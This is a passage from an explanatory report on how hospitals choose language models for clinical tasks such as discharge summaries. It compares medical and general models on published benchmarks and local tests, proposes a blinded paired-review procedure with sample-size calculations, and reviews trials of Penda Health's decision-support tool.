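|---|---|---|---|---|
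| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 | +0.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5 72B | 41.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B UltraMedical | 33.4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 | −5.7 |
| MeLLaMA 70B | 32.3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 | −6.8 |

Four of the five medical models did worse than the general models they were compared with. The two 70B medical models were built on older versions of Llama than the one in the comparison, so their lower scores combine the effects of medical training and an older base model. The two 8B models share the same version of Llama, and the medical one scored almost nine points lower.

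MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, is the exception. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), it beat the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size on every text-only set of medical questions. On BRIDGE its lead is only 0.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. Its results on the question sets therefore suggest a more reliable advantage on clinical text than it showed on BRIDGE.

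In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also concluded that general-purpose models do better than medical ones, but their evidence is weak. Three of their four tests were exam or research questions, and their medical group included a tool for tagging terms in Chinese text. In their closest pair, Llama 3 8B scored 59.7% on MedQA and a medical version scored 57.2%, a gap within the margin of error.

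### Equal exam scores, different summaries

*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older study, allows a direct test of the claim about models of equal rank. It introduced ClinicBench and used it to test 11 general-purpose and 11 medical models. Three experts also compared summaries of hospital stays by many of these models with GPT-4's, without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how often they judged a model's summary at least as good as GPT-4's, across 100 summaries.

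| Model | Type | MedQA | Factual | Complete | Preferred | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | General-purpose | 45.8% | 65% | 70% | 73% | 63% |
| Meditron 70B | Medical | 45.7% | 79% | 72% | 54% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | General-purpose, newer | 78.8% | 73% | 81% | 85% | 78% |

Llama 2 and Meditron had almost identical MedQA scores, yet Meditron's summaries did much better on factual accuracy and safety. This is the best evidence here for the first claim. The experts nevertheless preferred Llama 2's summaries, so a hospital choosing by a preference-based ranking would have picked the less accurate model.

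Llama 3 closed most of the gap with Meditron without special medical training. It came within six points of Meditron on factual accuracy and four on safety, both differences within the margin of error, and clearly led on preference. All these models are now outdated. Liu and colleagues also suggest that some of what a model invents could help clinicians by widening the range of possible diagnoses. That might be true of a brainstorming tool, but an invented diagnosis in a discharge summary is an error that the next doctor may act on.

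### Why medical training can fail to help

Medical models usually start from an existing general-purpose model, and a newer general model may come out while the medical team collects data, trains and tests. Wu and colleagues give outdated base models as one reason medical models lag on BRIDGE. Llama 3 scored 33 points higher than Llama 2 on MedQA, whereas Meditron scored no higher than Llama 2. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier which base model its product uses and when that model came out.

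The training material also matters. Wu and colleagues say that much of it comes from research literature instead of patient records, and that some medical models rely too heavily on question sets. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 30,000 items from each of four kinds of material separately, and then on all four kinds together. In the table, the reasoning score covers exams and treatment questions, and the writing score measures word overlap with reference texts. The last two columns again give the share of hospital summaries that experts judged at least as good as GPT-4's.

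| Training material | Reasoning | Writing | Factual | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 10.5 | 41% | 62% |
| Patient dialogues | 41.5 | 10.1 | 46% | 54% |
| Exam-style questions | 42.1 | 9.5 | 49% | 45% |
| Medical articles | 41.6 | 9.7 | 53% | 44% |
| Clinical entries from Britain's NHS | 42.4 | 10.8 | 58% | 51% |
| All four (120,000 items) | 44.0 | 11.8 | 64% | 63% |

Training on exam-style questions raised the reasoning score and lowered the writing score, so it could move a model up an exam leaderboard while making it worse at drafting. In Alaa and colleagues' study, PMY MedLLama similarly beat Llama 3 on MedQA but did worse on real cases from hospital records. Training on varied material avoided the trade-off in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though the mixture was also four times as large. John Snow Labs trained its small model on both summarizing and question answering,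 which may be why the model did well in CLEVER.

Narrow training can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. On BRIDGE, several medical models more often gave replies that did not fit the required format. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised OpenBioLLM 8B's score from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron 70B's from 15.7 to 32.1. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so these models must already have had much of the ability. MedGemma scored 52.0 with examples, fifth among all 95 models. A hospital that tests a medical model without examples may reject it for a fault that a better prompt would fix.

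Examples in the prompt don't always help. Wu and colleagues found that they greatly improved the extraction of medical terms and events, while Liu and colleagues found that they made their older models worse at extraction. Liu's team suspects that the examples often had little to do with the text the model was given. Both teams used ready-made prompts, so a hospital has to try its own template and past letters.

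Products for clinicians can improve on a model without retraining it. With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model can then use a guideline that appeared after its training, and the doctor can check the reference. In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality, at 38.8 points, even though the general-purpose models could search the web. The researchers credit engineering and customization for its users, but they did not test which part of the product made the difference. Searching the literature would probably help less with a discharge summary, because the necessary facts are in the patient's chart.

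### What a medical leaderboard adds

The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Its nine columns are MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six MMLU subjects. A plain average would give MMLU two-thirds of the weight, although some of its subjects have few questions. Medical genetics has only 100, so a model that scores 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

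Nagarajan and colleagues compared this leaderboard with its general counterpart, the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks cover mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. Nearly all of the 33 models they call medical are small general-purpose models, including GPT-2. Using scores from January 2025, they put every benchmark on the same scale and added up the score differences between each pair of models. They then repeatedly merged the most similar models into groups.

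Both leaderboards split the models into a strong group and a weak group. The medical scores put 22 of the 33 models in the strong group, and the general scores put 20 there. The leaderboards disagreed only on Vicuna 7B and an early Mistral 7B, so as a rough filter, the medical leaderboard added almost nothing to the general one. This agreement is unsurprising, since the weak group consisted mostly of very small models. It doesn't show that the two leaderboards would rank the strong models in the same order. The study also included no closed commercial models and none above 14 billion parameters.

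The medical scores also largely duplicate one another. Of the 36 pairs of medical benchmarks, 35 were significantly correlated, compared with 8 of 15 pairs on the general leaderboard. A buyer may therefore learn little more from nine medical scores than from two or three. The general leaderboard includes a test of how well models follow instructions, using 500 prompts and a program to check the responses. Scores on this test were not significantly correlated with those for mathematics or graduate-level science. A hospital that needs a model to keep to a template might learn more from this test than from another anatomy score, though Nagarajan and colleagues did not compare either with clinical work.

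In Kim and Yoon's comparison, MedQA tracked clinical results only slightly better than a test of school arithmetic did, and PubMedQA and MMLU anatomy tracked them much less well than either. A leaderboard that averages all nine medical benchmarks could therefore predict clinical work less well than MedQA alone, or even than a general test with no medical content. The case for a medical ranking is stronger when the ranking is based on clinical tasks, as MedHELM's is. Gemini 2.0 Flash placed much lower there than on general rankings.

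## How hospitals choose, and what a test on their own records adds

Privacy rules, hardware, price and medical record software exclude most of the models on a public leaderboard before a hospital compares quality. A test on the hospital's own records can then compare the remaining models and, unlike a ranking, can show that none of them is good enough. But it may take hundreds of records to show which of two good models makes fewer serious errors.

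### What narrows the field

The best evidence on how hospitals choose language models comes from accounts that individual hospitals have published. These hospitals probably have more technical staff than most. The survey of 2,425 American hospitals mentioned earlier covered predictive models in general, not how hospitals choose between language models.

Privacy was a main constraint for Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the hospital's policy of running medical applications on site so that patient data never leave its network. The policy excludes every model whose developer keeps the weights private, however high it ranks. Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, on a $400,000 server. Griot and colleagues say smaller models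 do about as well on many retrieval and summarizing tasks and can run on hardware costing less than $50,000. A hospital with that budget and the same policy can ignore most of a general leaderboard and look only at small open models.

Chinese hospitals have similar problems, according to a report of 24 November 2026 by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Chen Xiuyuan, a chest surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, said many hospitals could not serve thousands of users at peak times with a model on their own machines. Gu Jinjie of Ant Group's health division said many hospitals had bought ready-made AI machines and left them idle because the models were so large and expensive to run. Ant was launching a smaller model at the same event, so Gu had a commercial reason to stress this.

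Contracts and record software limit the choice further. Saint-Luc wanted an assistant that opens inside its record system, Epic, so doctors would not have to switch programs. A hospital that buys a drafting feature from its records supplier may have no say in which model the feature uses.

Speed can also matter more than quality. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* why Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. GPT-4o worked well with a few examples in the prompt and answered quickly. Reasoning models handled hard questions better, but Penda found speed more important because slow advice arrives after the clinician has decided. A buyer can't compare models' speed using a leaderboard that reports only answer quality.

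### Six small models in a Swiss hospital

The University Hospital of Lausanne tested six open models on seven tasks based on real French-language records (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026, *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*). The models had 8 to 24 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital with modest hardware to run. The prompts contained no worked examples.

Several of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the items in the record that the model extracted. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

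| Task | Best result | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval of a fact from a text | F1 of 0.998 | Llama 3.1 |
| Finding details that identify the patient | F1 of 0.34 | Not named in the summary of results |
| Extracting side effects of immunotherapy | F1 of 0.35 | Phi-4 |
| Translating medical text | Highest similarity score | Phi-4 |
| Summarizing discharge letters | Word-overlap score of 0.169 | Llama 3.1 |
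| Rewriting discharge notes for patients | Clinicians dissatisfied to neutral | None consistently satisfactory |
| Supporting clinical decisions | Clinicians dissatisfied to neutral | None consistently satisfactory |

The best model varied from task to task, as it did on MedHELM and BRIDGE. The hospital also learned that even the best of the six was inadequate on most of these tasks, which a ranking alone would not have shown.

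The test also included RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model that a buyer might not find on a leaderboard of chat models. The researchers trained it only to find identifying details, and it scored 0.94 on that task, nearly three times as high as the best of the six. Phi-4 scored highest in translation, while Meditron3-Phi4, a medical version of it, was the worst of the six. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of Meditron3-Phi4's translations.

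These results don't establish how well small models do in general. The models were already some months old when the team submitted the paper in November 2025. Worked examples, which raised most models' scores on BRIDGE, might have helped here too. The low word-overlap score for summaries is weak evidence of poor quality, though the clinicians' ratings of the rewritten notes also suggest it. Newer models also need less hardware for their size. Ant's November 2026 model has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.5 billion at a time, and the company says it runs on a laptop.

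### A leaderboard against a cheap local test

Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, compared leaderboard scores with a local test. They needed a model to extract 19 kinds of information, such as medicines, allergies and the stage of gum disease, from dental notes without sending the notes outside the institution. They picked 12 small open models by their published scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

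They then had each model write and test its own prompts. For each kind of information, the model received a short definition and example sentences, and wrote an instruction for extracting it. The model checked the instruction against a list of criteria, such as whether it explained what to leave out, and revised it if needed. It then applied the instruction to other sentences, and a program compared the output with dentists' labels. The model repeated this until its F1 reached 0.8 or it had done five rounds. It produced 20 instructions for each kind of information, and the researchers kept up to three of the best. The model's F1 on a further set of sentences was its screening score.

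Chuang and colleagues checked the screening by running the models on 1,000 other notes that dentists had labelled. Ten models completed the process, and eight of those had usable leaderboard scores.

| Measure used to rank the models | Models | τ with the results on 1,000 notes | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-screening | 10 | 0.82 | 91% |
| MMLU | 8 | 0.64 | 82% |
| IFEval | 8 | 0.57 | 79% |

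The comparison is fairer if all three measures cover the same eight models. For those models, the published F1 scores give a τ of 0.86 for self-screening, which means it put 26 of 28 pairs of models in the right order, compared with 23 for MMLU and 22 for IFEval. (For all ten models, the published scores give a τ of 0.87, slightly more than the reported 0.82.) A lead of three or four pairs is encouraging but could easily be smaller in another set of models.

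The leaderboards were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked the candidates by their MMLU and IFEval scores, which restricted the range of those scores, as described earlier. MMLU still ordered a much larger share of pairs correctly than MedQA did for extraction in Kim and Yoon's data, where the figure was 60%. This may be partly because the ten models here differed so much, with F1 scores from 0.33 to 0.78 on the 1,000 notes.

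The screening relied on 200 notes that four dentists had labelled over four rounds, although Chuang and colleagues call it label-free. It does avoid the need to label 1,000 notes. A hospital with 200 labelled notes could instead score every candidate model on them with one shared prompt, and the study doesn't show whether self-prompting would lead to a better choice.

Small samples make parts of the score unreliable. The 200 notes mentioned race only four times, so for that item the models were tested on the same mentions they had used to write their instructions. One of Llama 3.1 8B's instructions for finding medical conditions had an F1 of 0.90 on the first set of sentences and 0.09 on the next. The screening also predicted recall less well than F1, with a τ of 0.58, which matters if the hospital's main worry is a missed allergy.

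Further training can change the order again. Llama 3.1 8B rose from sixth of the ten models to second, with an F1 of 0.81, after the researchers trained it on the dental notes. The same training lowered Gemma 2 9B's F1 from 0.62 to 0.02. A hospital that plans to adapt a model therefore has to test the adapted version.

The screening took between 4 and 16 hours for each of the ten models. Two others had passed the leaderboard filter, but one ran for more than two days and the other for more than four, and both scored close to zero, so the researchers dropped them. Local screening takes little staff time for extraction because a program can mark the answers, but a hospital that wants a model to write discharge summaries needs people to read them.

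### A selection procedure

For discharge summaries, the evidence so far suggests the following steps.

1. Define the task and its harmful errors. Staff write down what the model will receive, what a good summary contains, and which errors could injure a patient, such as an invented allergy or a missing change to a blood thinner. They also set a maximum error rate above which the hospital will buy nothing. A length limit is useful too. Chen told Yicai that doctors will read four or five hundred characters of output but have almost no practical use for several thousand, whereas longer notes tend to score higher in Vals AI's ranking.

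2. Draw up a shortlist. The hospital removes every model that it can't legally or practically run, then picks three or four of the rest by their scores on the closest published tasks. For discharge summaries, these are MedHELM's discharge benchmark and BRIDGE's task on hospital stays, rather than either suite's overall rank or MedQA. A gap of one or two points is no reason to drop a model. A promising model that is too new for the rankings can go straight into the test.

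3. Run a blinded paired review. Every candidate summarizes the same records with the same template, and clinicians judge the drafts in random order without knowing which model wrote them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes breaking a text into single statements and checking each against the source, which catches inventions. To catch omissions, reviewers need a list of essential facts that someone has drawn up from the chart beforehand. They should record serious errors separately from their preferences, since experts in the ClinicBench study preferred the less accurate of two models. The records should be different from those that staff used to refine the prompt.

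4. Check the full cost, including the time that doctors spend on corrections. Suppose one model costs 4 cents per draft and another 40 cents, but the second model's drafts take a minute less to correct. If a doctor's time costs $60 an hour, that minute is worth $1, so the more expensive model is cheaper overall.

5. Retest after each update. The hospital keeps the test records, the list of facts and the exact version and settings of the model, then compares the old and new versions in the same way as two rival products. Its contract should allow it to keep the old version until the test is complete.

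A paired review can use more than the written record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied two clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinics compared the plans without knowing which had the model's help, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. A physician on site might notice something about the patient that the health worker missed, which a reviewer with only the notes can't do.

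Sayed and Schuldt propose a similar sequence, called the Model Selection Methodology. The first stage covers the essentials: the type of task, the model's size and computing cost, its license, and risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The second covers gaps that a buyer can fix with extra work, including medical specialization, language and software support. The third covers benchmark results, community votes, an early prototype on the buyer's own data, and practical matters such as how the buyer gets access to the model.

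Sayed and Schuldt's method also puts hard constraints before quality, but it leaves more to the buyer's judgment. They say the third stage need not disqualify any model, whereas the local test in the procedure above can rule out all of them. They don't specify how many records to test or how to blind the reviewers. They wrote mainly for developers who want to train a model further, which explains their focus on licenses and source code. For a hospital, the method of accessing a model belongs in the first stage because it determines where patient data go.

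Community votes, such as download counts, are of little use to a hospital choosing a model. In Sayed and Schuldt's September 2025 snapshot, the most downloaded text model on Hugging Face was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with 11.6 million downloads. No hospital would use it for discharge summaries. Sayed and Schuldt also warn that automated systems can inflate download counts.

### How many records a test needs

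In a paired review, only some records help to show which of two models is safer. If both drafts contain a serious error, or neither does, the record doesn't favour either model. Let p be the share of records in which only model A's draft contains a serious error, and q the share in which only model B's does. The number of records needed to detect the difference is about

n = [1.96√(p + q) + 0.84√(p + q − (p − q)²)]² / (p − q)²

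The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so two equally safe models would appear different one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Suppose p is 7% and q is 3%. Then p + q is 0.10 and p − q is 0.04, so n is (0.620 + 0.264)² / 0.0016, or about 490 records. In a test of that size, the hospital would expect about 34 records in which only A made a serious error and 15 in which only B did.

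| Only A makes a serious error | Only B makes a serious error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | about 100 |
| 7% | 3% | about 490 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |

A smaller test can still improve the choice. With 100 records and rates of 7% and 3%, the hospital would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. But the safer model would have fewer one-sided errors about 87% of the time, and the other model would have fewer only about 7% of the time. If the two models cost the same, the hospital loses nothing by choosing the one with fewer errors, though it can't claim to have shown that this model is safer.

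Serious errors may be even rarer than in these examples. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared a chatbot's and clinicians' answers to questions about glucose monitoring in diabetes. Reviewers raised major safety concerns in 3 of 432 ratings for the chatbot's answers and 3 of 432 for the clinicians'. Three reviewers rated each answer, so the ratings were not fully independent. Even if they had been, the true rate for either group could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%, so the equal counts don't show that the two were equally safe.

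Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only 60% of serious errors, and no record has an error in both drafts, the observed rates fall from 7% and 3% to 4.2% and 1.8%. The test then needs about 815 records instead of 490. Practice can make reviewers more consistent. The four dentists in the study by Chuang and colleagues agreed on 62% of items in their second round of labelling and 85% in the fourth, after discussing their differences between rounds.

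All this is a lot of work for a small hospital. If checking one draft against a chart takes ten minutes, checking two drafts for each of 490 records takes about 163 hours, and a second reviewer doubles that. Using a model as the judge could reduce the work, but it may exaggerate differences. When Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without Penda's tool, treatment errors were 22% lower with the tool by GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% lower by physicians' ratings.

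Hospitals could share the work instead. If ten of them each tested 49 records, each reviewer would need about 16 hours. Each hospital would report only the number of records in which A alone made a serious error and the number in which B alone did, so no patient data would have to leave the hospital. The hospitals would have to use the same definition of a serious error and the same model versions. They should publish each hospital's counts separately, because a model that is safer overall could be less safe at a hospital whose notes are in a different language or style.

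### When the workflow matters more than the model

Even a well-chosen model may not improve care. Chen told Yicai that a recent Ugandan study in *Nature Medicine* found no improvement in patients' outcomes when AI worked fully automatically. The trial that best fits this description took place in Kenya, and its AI did not work alone. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without Penda's tool in 16 clinics. The tool used GPT-4o to check the record during the visit, and the officers could ignore its advice.

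The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial doesn't show a benefit, though it can't rule out a small one. Hospitalizations and deaths were even rarer, so detecting a modest effect on them might have taken more than 100,000 patients.

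The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had it. They also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning, and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. In 72%, the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow it unjustified. They rated only 8% of the advice neutral or worse, so the bigger problem in these cases was how officers used it. (These figures don't cover problems that the tool failed to flag.)

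With an earlier version of Penda's tool, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically and interrupts only for serious problems. In Korom and colleagues' study of 39,849 visits, officers with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it, and the effect grew after Penda began encouraging them to use it. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

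Tao, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) adapted the same model in two ways for a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist visit. The version they designed with local users and staff did better than the one with additional training on local conversations. How people use a tool also matters when patients ask their own questions. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search.

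Both studies of Penda's tool used GPT-4o, so they don't show how much a better model would have helped, but they do show that a hospital should test each model in the system its staff will use. For example, Saint-Luc's assistant gives the model up to 20 of the hospital's documents about a patient, with a limit of 50,000 characters. If the note about a stopped blood thinner is not among them, even the best model can't include it in the summary. Speech tools have a similar problem. Chen pointed out that a surgeon who suspects lung cancer from a scan may not say so aloud during the visit, so a model given only the conversation will leave the suspicion out of the note.
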